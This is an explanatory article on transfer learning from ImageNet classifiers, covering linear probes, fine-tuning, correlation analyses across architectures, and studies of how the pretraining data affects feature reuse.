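# ImageNet accuracy and transfer: why better classifiers usually give better features, and when regularisation or inductive bias makes them worse

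## What does it mean for an ImageNet classifier to transfer to a new task?

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task and reusing it on another. In computer vision, the first task has very often been ImageNet classification, which means naming the object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 classes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that practitioners often have a classification problem with different labels. They may have a few thousand photographs of flowers or car models, and they start from a network already trained on ImageNet because this usually works better than training one from scratch. Many such networks are free to download, but picking the one with the highest ImageNet score makes sense only if a better ImageNet classifier is also a better starting point.

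### ImageNet and its score

"ImageNet" can mean the full database or the benchmark drawn from it. The database sorts more than 14 million photographs under nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. The benchmark uses 1,000 of those nouns as classes and has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to ImageNet's download page. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built the benchmark in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and report 732 to 1,300 training images per class. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines, then paid crowd workers to check whether each one showed the object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

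That error rate is low, but *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the workers only confirmed a proposed label, without seeing alternatives. Each photograph also has only one label, so a network that names another object in the picture gets no credit. The classes are unevenly distributed too, with 120 dog breeds and very few flowers.

ImageNet accuracy is the share of validation images for which the network's first guess is right (top-1 accuracy). Random guessing would get 0.1%. The annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017 allowed five guesses, and on that measure the winning error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25% (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). To get a spread of weak and strong classifiers, *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) drew 40 networks from a public results table of 1,556 rows,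 with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%.

### From photograph to features to class scores

For example, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results, so each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each position. The next layer does the same to those maps, and so on through dozens of layers. Early layers often respond to edges, colours and textures (*Transfer Learning*, university course notes), and deeper layers combine these into more abstract patterns.

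After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map to a single number, a step called global average pooling that *Network In Network* (2013) proposed. ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps at that point, so it turns every photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers. These numbers are the penultimate-layer features, and the part of the network that produces them is the backbone.

Only the classification layer remains. Write h for the list of features. For each class k the layer has its own list of weights w_k and a constant b_k, and it computes a score, or logit:

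z_k = w_k · h + b_k

A function called softmax then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training adjusts all the weights, in both the backbone and the last layer, to reduce the average −log p of the correct class over the training images. The last layer can only draw flat boundaries through the space of features, so the backbone has to arrange the photographs so that flat boundaries can separate the classes. The objective includes no distinctions beyond those among the 1,000 classes, so if the features also separate species of flower, they do so as a by-product.

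### One flower dataset, three procedures

*Automated flower classification over a large number of classes* (Nilsback and Zisserman, 2008) introduced a set of 8,189 photographs of flowers common in the United Kingdom, most of them from the web. The released version has 102 classes, and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 1,020 training, 1,020 validation and 6,149 test images. Researchers usually choose their settings using the validation images, then retrain on the training and validation sets together, which gives 2,040 photographs, or twenty per class. Nilsback and Zisserman also trained on twenty per class, and reached 72.8% accuracy with hand-designed measures of colour, shape and texture.

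Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on the flowers dataset and eleven others. They used each network in three ways, and the results for ResNet-50 on the flowers show how these differ. Memory of the test photographs cannot explain the results, because a search for duplicates found one flower training image but no flower test images in the ImageNet training set.

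A **linear probe** keeps the backbone's weights fixed after ImageNet training. Each flower photograph passes through the backbone once to produce 2,048 numbers, called frozen features, and a new linear classifier with 102 outputs learns to predict the species from those numbers alone. The classifier has about 209,000 weights to fit, compared with 23.5 million in the backbone. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that every local optimum is also a global one, so a good result does not depend on the starting weights. ResNet-50 reaches 93.2% this way. Because the backbone cannot adapt, this is the most direct of the three tests of what the features already contain.

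**Fine-tuning** starts from the same pretrained weights with a new 102-way layer on top, but updates all the weights. Kornblith and colleagues ran 20,000 steps with 256 photographs in each, so training went through every flower picture about 2,500 times. Accuracy rose to 97.5%. A good fine-tuning result is harder to interpret than a good probe result, because the useful features may have been present from the start or may have formed during fine-tuning.

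**Training from random initialisation**, or from scratch, keeps the architecture (the layout of the layers) but discards the ImageNet weights. Training took the same number of steps, but the range of learning rates tried was ten times higher because random weights have to change more. ResNet-50 got 87.9%. This result doesn't depend on any ImageNet photographs, so if networks with high ImageNet accuracy also do well from scratch, the reason is their architecture, not their ImageNet weights.

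Fine-tuning usually gives the highest accuracy, as it does on the flowers. It beat the linear probe in 179 of the 192 pairs of network and dataset, and beat training from scratch in 189. Which of the other two comes second depends heavily on the dataset. ResNet-50 trained from scratch beat the linear probe on six of the twelve datasets, including a set of 196 car models, where it scored 88.5% to the probe's 59.5%. Birchfield also finds fine-tuning ahead of both in a far smaller experiment, telling cats from trucks with 15 training photographs of each. A small network first trained to tell aeroplanes from cars scored 69.5% with its backbone frozen and 76.7% after fine-tuning, against 63.6% when trained from scratch. Frozen features from a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 98.1% with the same 30 training photographs. Birchfield warns that part of this last gain is an unfair advantage,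 because ImageNet's classes already include cats and several kinds of vehicle, an overlap that is less of a problem with the flowers.

### Regularisers and inductive biases

The linear probe on the flowers learns from 2,040 photographs, each described by 2,048 features. With at least as many features as examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. So a perfect fit to the training set is no evidence that the classifier will do well on new photographs.

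The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. Kornblith and colleagues minimised the sum of −log p over the training photographs plus a term λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried 45 values of λ and kept the one that worked best on the validation images. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller and reduces the fit to the training set, but at a good value the classifier makes fewer mistakes on new photographs. The penalty is a regulariser, which is a change to training meant to improve accuracy on unseen images, often while reducing the fit to the training images.

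People also use regularisers when they pretrain networks on ImageNet. While a penalty on the flower probe changes only the probe, a regulariser during pretraining changes the backbone, and therefore the features reused by everyone who builds on it.

An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others, built into the architecture, the objective or the training procedure. Convolution is the standard example. Because the same filter slides over the whole image, a network that learns a petal pattern in the top left corner also detects it in the bottom right. A network with separate weights for every position could learn to do the same, but it would need training images with petals in every corner, and twenty photographs per species are too few for that. The penalty on large weights is also an inductive bias, because it favours small weights among classifiers that fit the data about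 equally well.

### Comparing accuracies across datasets

Measuring how well a network transfers in general requires combining its results on several datasets. Averaging the raw accuracies is a poor way to do this because it treats a rise from 50% to 51% the same as a rise from 98% to 99%, although the first removes one in fifty of the mistakes and the second removes half.

Kornblith and colleagues therefore converted every accuracy p to log odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones:

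logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

(The log odds are also called the logit, but they are a different quantity from the class scores above, which share that name.) Adding a fixed amount to the log odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For example, an increase of 0.5 multiplies the odds by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. For a network at 60% accuracy, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.47, which raises accuracy to about 71%. For a network at 90%, the odds rise from 9 to 14.8, which raises accuracy to about 94%. The two gains are the same size on the log odds scale.

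The choice of scale can change which gain looks larger. For ResNet-50 on the flowers dataset, accuracy rises by 5.3 percentage points from training from scratch (87.9%) to a linear probe (93.2%), and by only 4.3 from the probe to fine-tuning (97.5%). In log odds, the gains are 0.63 and 1.05, so the second looks larger, and fine-tuning did remove a larger share of the remaining mistakes. Log odds are still a convention, and they suit this purpose to the extent that a better network multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by roughly the same factor on easy and hard datasets.

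With every result on one scale, each network becomes a point on a graph. Its horizontal position x is its ImageNet accuracy in log odds, and its vertical position y is its transfer accuracy in log odds, averaged over the datasets. The correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the networks. The value of r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variation in transfer accuracy that the line accounts for, so an r of 0.55 corresponds to about 30%.

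A high r means that the points lie close to a line, but it doesn't measure how steep the line is. It also doesn't guarantee that the network with the higher ImageNet score will do better on any particular dataset. Inception v4, another convolutional network, scores 79.9% on ImageNet against ResNet-50's 76.9%, yet its linear probe on the flowers scores 93.0% against ResNet-50's 93.2%. Nor does a correlation show that higher ImageNet accuracy causes better transfer. Networks that score higher on ImageNet may also be larger or have better-designed layers, and either could raise both accuracies independently. If so, a change that raises ImageNet accuracy in some other way might not raise transfer accuracy.

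When Kornblith and colleagues trained 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and linear-probe accuracy on other tasks was 0.99. But several common regularisers raised ImageNet accuracy slightly and made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. ImageNet accuracy can therefore rank different architectures almost perfectly by how well their features transfer, yet rank two training runs of the same architecture in the wrong order.

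## Do more accurate ImageNet architectures transfer better?

Before 2018, researchers studying this question compared only a few networks at a time. Chatfield and colleagues tested three, and the two that needed more computation did better on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Azizpour and colleagues found that deeper networks did better on many tasks, while wider ones (with more filters per layer) did worse. In object detection (locating objects as well as naming them), systems built on more accurate ImageNet classifiers also tended to be more accurate. Kornblith and colleagues note that this work offered some evidence that more accurate ImageNet networks transfer better, but that nobody had tested this systematically.

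### Sixteen networks, one training recipe

The 16 networks belong to five convolutional families: Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet. Their backbones range from 2.2 million weights (MobileNet v2) to 84.7 million (NASNet-A Large).

Kornblith and colleagues retrained all 16 networks, although published weights were available for each. They trained each one on ImageNet in batches of 4,096 images, with the same optimiser, random crops, colour changes and schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. They left out several optional regularisers that the designers of some networks had used. Only the length of training varied. To set it for each network, they first trained a copy with about 50,000 training images held out, noted the step at which its accuracy on those images peaked, and then trained the final version on the full training set for that many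 steps.

The retrained networks scored between 71.6% (MobileNet v2) and 80.8% (NASNet-A Large) on ImageNet. Fifteen of the 16 came within half a percentage point of their published accuracy or exceeded it, which suggests that the shared training recipe did not handicap them. The exception was NASNet-A Large, which lost about two points, mostly because it was trained without its usual regularisers.

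The table lists the 12 datasets, with the lowest and highest accuracy that any of the 16 networks reached on each.

| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Training images | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | dishes | 101 | 75,750 | 68.2–78.6 | 85.5–90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | small pictures of objects | 10 | 50,000 | 88.2–93.8 | 95.7–98.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | small pictures of objects | 100 | 50,000 | 70.6–79.2 | 80.8–87.7 |
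| Birdsnap | bird species | 500 | 47,386 | 46.3–62.8 | 68.3–78.4 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 397 | 19,850 | 57.6–65.8 | 60.5–66.4 |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 196 | 8,144 | 49.8–67.9 | 88.5–93.3 |
| FGVC Aircraft | aircraft models | 100 | 6,667 | 51.5–63.3 | 72.8–89.0 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | everyday objects | 20 | 5,011 | 80.0–85.8 | 82.1–87.4 |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 3,760 | 70.1–75.0 | 72.8–78.1 |
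| Oxford-IIIT Pets | cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,680 | 87.4–93.5 | 89.4–94.5 |
| Caltech-101 | objects | 102 | 3,060 | 90.8–95.1 | 89.1–94.9 |
| Oxford 102 Flowers | flower species | 102 | 2,040 | 91.7–94.9 | 96.6–98.5 |

The 12 datasets cover varied subjects, but *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) found that they all came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. ImageNet's photographs came from the same kind of search.

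### Measuring transfer

The linear probe is L2-regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights. Kornblith and colleagues fitted it without augmentation (flipped or cropped copies of the pictures) and tried penalties from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁵. Because the fitting problem is convex, little besides the features could affect the result.

Fine-tuning has no such guarantee, and a network can do badly just because the learning rate doesn't suit it. The other important setting is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Early experiments showed that the best weight decay went down as the learning rate went up, so the search varied the ratio between the two. It covered seven learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, each with seven ratios and with no weight decay, for a total of 56 combinations. Across 16 networks and 12 datasets, that makes 10,752 training runs. For each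 pair of network and dataset, the search kept the combination that did best on the validation images.

To combine datasets of different difficulty, Kornblith and colleagues converted each accuracy to log odds and subtracted the average for that dataset. If x_md is the log odds of network m on dataset d, the adjusted value is

a_md = x_md − (1/16) Σ_n x_nd

where the sum runs over all 16 networks. A value of 0.2 means that the network's odds of a correct answer are exp(0.2), or 1.22, times what is typical for that dataset. A network's overall score is the average of its 12 adjusted values. The subtraction moves every network's overall score by the same amount, so it has no effect on the correlation with ImageNet accuracy. Its use is in the error bars, which would otherwise mostly reflect the fact that birds are harder than flowers.

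### The main result

The correlation r between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 for fine-tuned networks. The rank correlations, which use only the order of the networks, were 0.99 and 0.97. When the same architectures were trained from random weights, the correlation was only 0.55.

The odds of a correct answer on ImageNet are about 1.6 times as high for Inception-ResNet v2, the network with the best frozen features, as for MobileNet v2. Nearly all of this gain carried over to the frozen features. Averaging the two networks' published scores on the 12 datasets gives almost the same factor for linear probes, and about 1.5 after fine-tuning.

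The choice of classifier made little difference. Results from a support vector machine, another linear classifier, correlated at 0.998 with those from logistic regression. Logistic regression with augmented images again gave a correlation of 0.99 with ImageNet accuracy. Overlap between the datasets can't explain much of this correlation. CIFAR-100 had the largest share of test images that were also in ImageNet's training set, about 2.3%, and removing them lowered the best fine-tuned accuracy only from 87.7% to 87.5%.

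Fine-tuning failed to beat the linear probe in 13 of 192 cases, ten of them on Caltech-101. That dataset is small and its linear probes already scored above 90%, so fine-tuning had little room to improve on them.

At the time, many researchers were designing special methods to get more out of a pretrained network. Kornblith and colleagues used plain fine-tuning and linear probes, and beat the best published results on textures, pets, Caltech-101 and flowers. On textures, for example, fine-tuned Inception v4 reached 78.1%, against 75.5% for a method that combined network features with hand-designed ones. With larger input pictures, they also beat the best published results on food and birds. They did worse on the other six datasets, although on three of those (cars and the two CIFAR sets) the best published results came from networks trained from scratch. A better network also did not make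 up for having less data. Other researchers had reached 85.4% on birds by collecting extra bird pictures from the web, while Kornblith and colleagues reached 81.8% at best.

### Single datasets

The correlation of 0.99 describes an average over 12 datasets, so it hides some of the variation on individual datasets. Each network does better than expected on some datasets and worse on others, and these deviations partly cancel in the average. If they were unrelated across datasets, averaging over 12 would shrink them by a factor of √12, or about 3.5.

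When calculated from the published scores for each dataset separately, r for fine-tuned networks is about 0.97 on PASCAL VOC, but only about 0.57 on aircraft and 0.53 on cars. ImageNet accuracy therefore accounts for little more than a quarter of the variation between networks on cars. With frozen features, r is about 0.74 on flowers.

Some of the reversals are large. NASNet-A Mobile scores 73.6% on ImageNet and MobileNet v1 scores 72.4%, but after fine-tuning on aircraft they score 72.8% and 85.8%. That 13-point gap is far too large to be due to chance in which pictures were in the test set. Smaller reversals may well be due to chance. The three ResNets get better on ImageNet as they get deeper (76.9%, 78.6% and 79.3%) and slightly worse on aircraft after fine-tuning (86.6%, 85.6% and 85.3%), but with 3,333 test pictures, each aircraft figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

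Which of two networks transfers better can also depend on whether they are fine-tuned or used as frozen feature extractors. Inception-ResNet v2 scores 80.3% on ImageNet, just above Inception v4 at 79.9%. Its frozen features are better on 11 of the 12 datasets, but after fine-tuning Inception v4 is better on all 12. ImageNet accuracy is not much help in choosing between two networks less than a point apart.

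### What 16 networks can establish

Kornblith and colleagues trained each architecture on ImageNet only once, so they could not measure how much the results would change with different random starting weights. The 16 networks also aren't independent tests, because networks in the same family share most of their design. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, for example, differ only in how many layers they stack. The usual 95% confidence interval for the fine-tuning correlation of 0.96 would run from 0.89 to 0.99 if all 16 networks counted as independent, and from about 0.5 to nearly 1 if only the five families did. The right interval is presumably somewhere in between. A positive relation is hard to doubt, but the correlation isn't known to two decimal places.

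The networks also differed in more than their design. The three with the highest ImageNet accuracy used images of 299 or 331 pixels a side, whereas 12 of the other 13 used 224. Larger images improve results on their own, and moving to 448 pixels raised the best aircraft result from 89.0% to 90.9%. The more accurate networks also tended to have more weights. The study therefore supports a claim about design, size and input resolution combined, but doesn't show which of them improved the features.

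All 16 architectures shared a training recipe, and the result depends on this. With their published weights instead, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy for frozen features was only 0.37. A published ImageNet score reflects both the architecture and how its designers trained it, and there is no reason to expect the two to transfer equally well to new tasks.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested the effect of training separately from architecture. They took 20 architectures that each have two sets of pretrained weights in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The second set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. They fitted linear probes on nine datasets, most of them web photographs, and the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy gave the better probe in only 37% of the comparisons.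 For one RegNet network, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9%, but linear-probe accuracy falls from 87.5% to 79.5% on flowers and from 42.8% to 25.9% on aircraft. The two sets of weights usually differ in several training choices at once, so these results don't show which choices hurt transfer.

The same problem shows up in larger collections. In *Vision Backbone Efficient Selection for Image Classification in Low-Data Regimes*, Guerin, Bansal and colleagues (2024) fitted logistic regression to the frozen features of 1,322 public backbones, with ten training pictures per class. Many of these were versions of ResNet-50 trained with labels on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, yet their accuracy on the same new dataset varied widely. Trying the largest backbones first was no better than trying them in random order, although accuracy increased with size in the matched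 comparison.

### Newer networks and a narrower range

All 16 networks are convolutional, and their ImageNet accuracies span about nine points, up to 80.8%. Many public networks now score well above that, and the study doesn't show whether the trend continues at those accuracies.

Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, ran a small test on 11 newer networks with ImageNet accuracies from 81.1% to 84.5%. Some are convolutional, some are transformers, which cut the picture into patches and learn which patches to compare with one another, and some use Mamba layers, which process the patches as a sequence. Hergenröther and Orvieto adapted the networks by visual prompting, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. It learns a fixed pattern of changes to every input picture, plus a small layer that converts the 1,000 ImageNet class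 scores into scores for the new classes. Averaged over eight datasets, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy was 0.60. On the six datasets that Kornblith and colleagues also used, it ranged from 0.31 (CIFAR-100) to 0.73 (food).

Some drop is to be expected from the narrow range alone. When the networks are closer together on ImageNet, the scatter around the line stays the same size while the differences along the line shrink. If the spread of ImageNet accuracies falls to a fraction k of what it was, and nothing else changes, a correlation r becomes

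r′ = k·r / √(1 − r² + k²·r²)

In log odds, the 11 newer networks are about half as spread out as the original 16. Putting k = 0.51 and r = 0.96 into the formula gives 0.87, so the narrower range explains only part of the fall to 0.60. The rest may come from the adaptation method, from the weights, which different groups trained differently, or from chance. With only 11 networks, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from roughly 0 to 0.88, so the result is compatible both with no correlation and with the 0.87 that the old relation would give over this range.

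*One Network Doesn't Rule Them All* (2022) matches the original design more closely. It compares variants of ResNet and of MobileNet after identical pretraining with SimCLR, which uses no labels and trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. Linear-probe accuracy on ten datasets again followed ImageNet accuracy closely where the pictures looked like ImageNet's, and less closely elsewhere. The relation was weaker among the MobileNets, and the ones with the highest ImageNet accuracy varied a lot on other tasks. So the relation does not seem to require labelled pretraining, but it may be looser within one family of similar networks than across families of very different sizes.

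### Five hundred random architectures

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) tested by far the largest set of architectures. They drew 500 convolutional networks at random from a design space with 16 adjustable settings, such as the number and width of the layers in each stage. They trained each network from random weights on ImageNet and, separately, on eight other datasets. The rank correlation between performance on ImageNet and on the other datasets averaged only 0.19. It was 0.48 for CIFAR-100 and −0.10 for CIFAR-10, so architectures that did better on ImageNet tended to do slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

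In the comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, by contrast, the network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy came last on both CIFAR sets after fine-tuning, and the one with the highest came first. Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Tuggener and colleagues tested whether designs that work well on ImageNet also work well elsewhere, and in their main experiment no network reused what it had learned from ImageNet. They also allowed only designs that need between 360 and 400 million operations per picture, whereas ResNet-152 needs 11.5 billion. If much of the original correlation came from larger networks doing better everywhere, holding computation fixed would remove it. Finally, the 16 networks in the earlier study were all published designs already known to work well, while Tuggener and colleagues drew theirs at random.

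Short training might also explain the low correlation. Tuggener and colleagues trained each network for only ten passes through ImageNet and 30 through CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 error rates were high, between about 18% and 40%. But when they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, the best error rate fell below 10% and the correlation with ImageNet dropped slightly further. They ran similar checks on two other datasets, but not on ImageNet.

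The number of classes mattered more. When the 500 networks were trained on only ten of ImageNet's classes, the correlation between their ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores rose from −0.10 to 0.45. Cutting the number of images while keeping all 1,000 classes raised the correlation much less. Deeper networks tended to do slightly better on the full ImageNet and worse on the ten-class version, so a ranking of architectures on 1,000 classes may not apply to a task with ten.

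Tuggener and colleagues also trained the 500 networks on seven of the eight datasets starting from their ImageNet weights. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy tended to rise most on the datasets where pretraining reduced errors most, and it changed little on the two CIFAR sets, where pretraining helped less. This suggests that when pretrained networks' accuracy on a new task tracks their ImageNet accuracy, the quality of their starting weights is part of the reason, along with how well their design suits the task.

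## Why would ImageNet accuracy carry over to other tasks?

The close relation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy on other tasks has three possible explanations. Architectures that do well on ImageNet may be good at learning from images in general. Training a better ImageNet classifier may produce features that are more useful for other tasks. Or the other tasks may have classes or photo sources so similar to ImageNet's that a network that does well on one will also do well on the other.

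All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If architecture is the reason, the networks should rank in much the same order when trained from random weights. If better features are the reason, the order should depend on the ImageNet weights. If the tasks' resemblance to ImageNet is the reason, pretraining should help less on tasks whose classes ImageNet lacks.

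### Better architectures

When Kornblith and colleagues trained their 16 architectures from random weights, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the 12 other datasets was 0.55. A correlation that strong would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images (food, birds, scenes and the two CIFAR sets), but only 0.29 on the seven smaller ones, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 16 networks. With pretrained weights, the correlation did not depend significantly on dataset size.

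Kornblith and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy reflects both a network's capacity (how complicated a function it can fit) and its inductive bias. When a task has only a few thousand training images, a suitable inductive bias may matter more than capacity, and ImageNet accuracy would then be a poor guide to performance on that task.

Inception-ResNet v2 scores 80.3% on ImageNet and MobileNet v2 scores 71.6%, but MobileNet v2 does better on some small datasets when both start from random weights. It leads on pets (78.5% against 76.9%), textures (63.7% against 59.6%) and PASCAL VOC (67.8% against 67.0%). With ImageNet weights, Inception-ResNet v2 does better on all three, both as a frozen feature extractor and after fine-tuning. Across all 16 networks, the published PASCAL VOC scores have a correlation with ImageNet accuracy of about 0.1 when training from scratch and 0.97 after fine-tuning.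 So architecture alone can't explain why ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer performance so well on that dataset.

Architecture explains some of the exceptions. NASNet-A Mobile trails MobileNet v1 by 13 points on aircraft after fine-tuning, and it also trails when both are trained from scratch, at 75.1% against 81.1%. On both cars and aircraft, NASNet-A Mobile ranks last of the 16 networks and Inception v4 ranks first, whether they are fine-tuned or trained from scratch.

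Tuggener and colleagues, who also trained their 500 random architectures from scratch, found even larger differences between datasets. The rank correlation with ImageNet was 0.97 for 291 species of ground beetle from London's Natural History Museum, −0.38 for natural scenes in six classes, and −0.44 for pictures with and without power lines. On the scenes and the power lines, deeper networks made more errors on the training images as well as the test images, so overfitting doesn't explain their worse results. These findings rule out the idea that a good ImageNet architecture is good for every image task. They also count against resemblance to ImageNet as the explanation for the correlations, because museum specimens look much less like its photographs than natural scenes do, and the number of classes fits the pattern better.

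### Better features

If better classifiers learn better features, then starting from ImageNet weights should help better classifiers more. On PASCAL VOC, it does. Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights instead of training from scratch raises MobileNet v2's score by 14 points, from 67.8% to 82.1%. It raises the score of Inception-ResNet v2, the better ImageNet classifier, by 20 points, from 67.0% to 86.7%.

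On cars and aircraft, however, pretraining adds almost nothing to the final accuracy. Inception v4, the best network on both, reaches 92.7% on cars from scratch and 93.3% after fine-tuning. On aircraft it reaches 88.8% and 89.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 3,333 test pictures. Fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch in only three cases, all on aircraft. A linear probe on Inception v4's frozen features gets only 64.2% on cars and 59.9% on aircraft, so the network has to learn most of what it needs for these tasks from the new pictures.

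Kornblith and colleagues conclude that architectures carry over to these two datasets even though the weights do not. Their results support this only weakly, because the scores of networks trained from scratch have a correlation of between 0.4 and 0.5 with ImageNet accuracy on each dataset.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on how much data the new task has. Kornblith and colleagues trained the public version of Inception v4 on subsets of several datasets. With between 47 and 800 pictures in total, linear probes did about as well as fine-tuning or better, and both did far better than training from scratch. As the subsets grew, this advantage shrank quickly on the datasets with fine distinctions between classes. On aircraft, training from scratch caught up with fine-tuning at only 1,600 pictures, or 16 per class. In practice it might take more pictures to catch up, because the experiment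 chose its training settings using a large validation set, which someone with only 1,600 labelled pictures would not have.

Pretraining saves time even when it doesn't raise the final accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues trained Inception v4 for different numbers of steps and noted when it reached 90% of its best odds of a correct answer. Fine-tuning took 26 passes through the training data on average, while training from scratch took 444, about 17 times as many. So ImageNet weights are a useful starting point even for classifying cars and aircraft, but with enough training a network can do nearly as well without them.

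Networks trained from scratch took an average of 19,531 steps to reach the 90% mark, and the main comparison stopped at 20,000, so some may not have reached their best accuracy. If the larger ones learn more slowly, longer training would give a correlation higher than 0.55.

### Resemblance to ImageNet

ImageNet's training set contains 12,455 pictures of cars, more than the 8,144 in the cars dataset. But they fall into only 10 broad classes, such as sports cars, while the cars dataset has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. ImageNet therefore provides many examples for learning to recognise cars, but little training in distinguishing one car model from another. It covers birds much better, with 59 classes.

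The table compares six datasets that require fine distinctions. The accuracies are for Inception v4, and the last column gives the share of mistakes that disappear when training starts from ImageNet weights instead of random ones. The distances are Fréchet inception distances (FID) from Fang and colleagues. FID compares the average and spread of the features that an Inception network computes for two sets of pictures, and a higher number means the sets differ more.

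| Dataset | Related ImageNet classes | FID from ImageNet | From scratch (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | most of the breeds | 77 | 81.2 | 93.7 | 66% |
| Birds | 59 | 94 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 10% |
| Food | about 45 | 108 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 25% |
| Flowers | very few | 140 | 93.9 | 98.5 | 75% |
| Cars | 10, all broad | 143 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 8% |
| Aircraft | few | 183 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 2% |

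Pets, cars and aircraft fit the idea that pretraining helps most when ImageNet has the right classes. Birds fit less well, but with over 47,000 training pictures the network can learn a lot without pretraining. Flowers are the real exception. ImageNet has very few flower classes, and the flowers are almost as far from ImageNet as the cars are, measured by FID, yet pretraining removes three-quarters of the mistakes. ImageNet accuracy also predicts fine-tuned accuracy much better on flowers, where the correlation is about 0.86, than on cars, where it is about 0.53.

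The small size of the flowers dataset, with 20 training pictures per species, can't be the whole reason pretraining helps there, because on aircraft the advantage had already gone at 16 pictures per class. Another reason may be that flower species differ in colour, texture and overall shape, which are useful for many ImageNet classes, while aircraft models differ in small details that are not.

The pretraining dataset closest in subject to the target task doesn't always give the best results either. Places, a large dataset of scene photographs, resembles the scene dataset SUN397 more closely than ImageNet does. But Kornblith and colleagues got better results on SUN397 by fine-tuning an Inception v4 pretrained on ImageNet than anyone had reported for a single network pretrained on Places. Those earlier networks had older architectures, so a better network seems to have made up for less suitable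 pretraining data.

All 12 datasets came from the web, so comparing them with each other can't measure how much a common source contributes. Even the aircraft pictures, which ten photographers took, came from an aviation photography website.

### Removing classes and images from pretraining

A more direct test is to change the pretraining data. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, did this with AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They pretrained it on altered versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it, mainly to detect objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. The usual score for detection is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

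| Pretraining | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 58.3 |
| ImageNet without the PASCAL classes | 57.8 |
| Half the images of every class | 57.0 |
| All images, sorted into 127 broad classes | 55.5 |
| Places | 53.8 |
| None | 41.3 |

Many of PASCAL VOC's 20 classes cover several ImageNet classes, so removing the overlap left 771 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The detection score barely changed, even though the network had learned its features from labels for other things. This is strong evidence that transfer doesn't require shared classes. It is weaker evidence that the training images needn't contain the same objects, because each photograph had only one label and the remaining ones could still have shown people, chairs or bottles in the background.

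The amount of data and the number of classes mattered less than many researchers had assumed. Sorting the images into 486 classes instead of 1,000 lowered the detection score by 1.7 points but raised the score for recognising human actions by 0.6. With the total number of images fixed, using more classes with fewer images each made little difference.

As Huh and colleagues added images or classes, ImageNet accuracy rose faster than accuracy on the new tasks. So a one-point gain in ImageNet accuracy from more data improves accuracy on other tasks less than the comparison between architectures would suggest. These results all come from one old network, and Huh and colleagues warn that their test tasks may be too similar to ImageNet.

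Class overlap matters more when the backbone stays frozen. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, pretrained 7,540 networks on random subsets of ImageNet's classes. They defined the influence of class C on a test picture t as

influence(C, t) = average of p(t) with C − average of p(t) without C

where p(t) is the probability that the adapted network gives to the correct answer, and the averages run over networks whose pretraining included or excluded C. The most helpful ImageNet classes for CIFAR-10 closely matched its own classes, such as the tailed frog for frogs and the sorrel horse for horses. Removing the most helpful classes hurt the frozen features far more than removing random ones.

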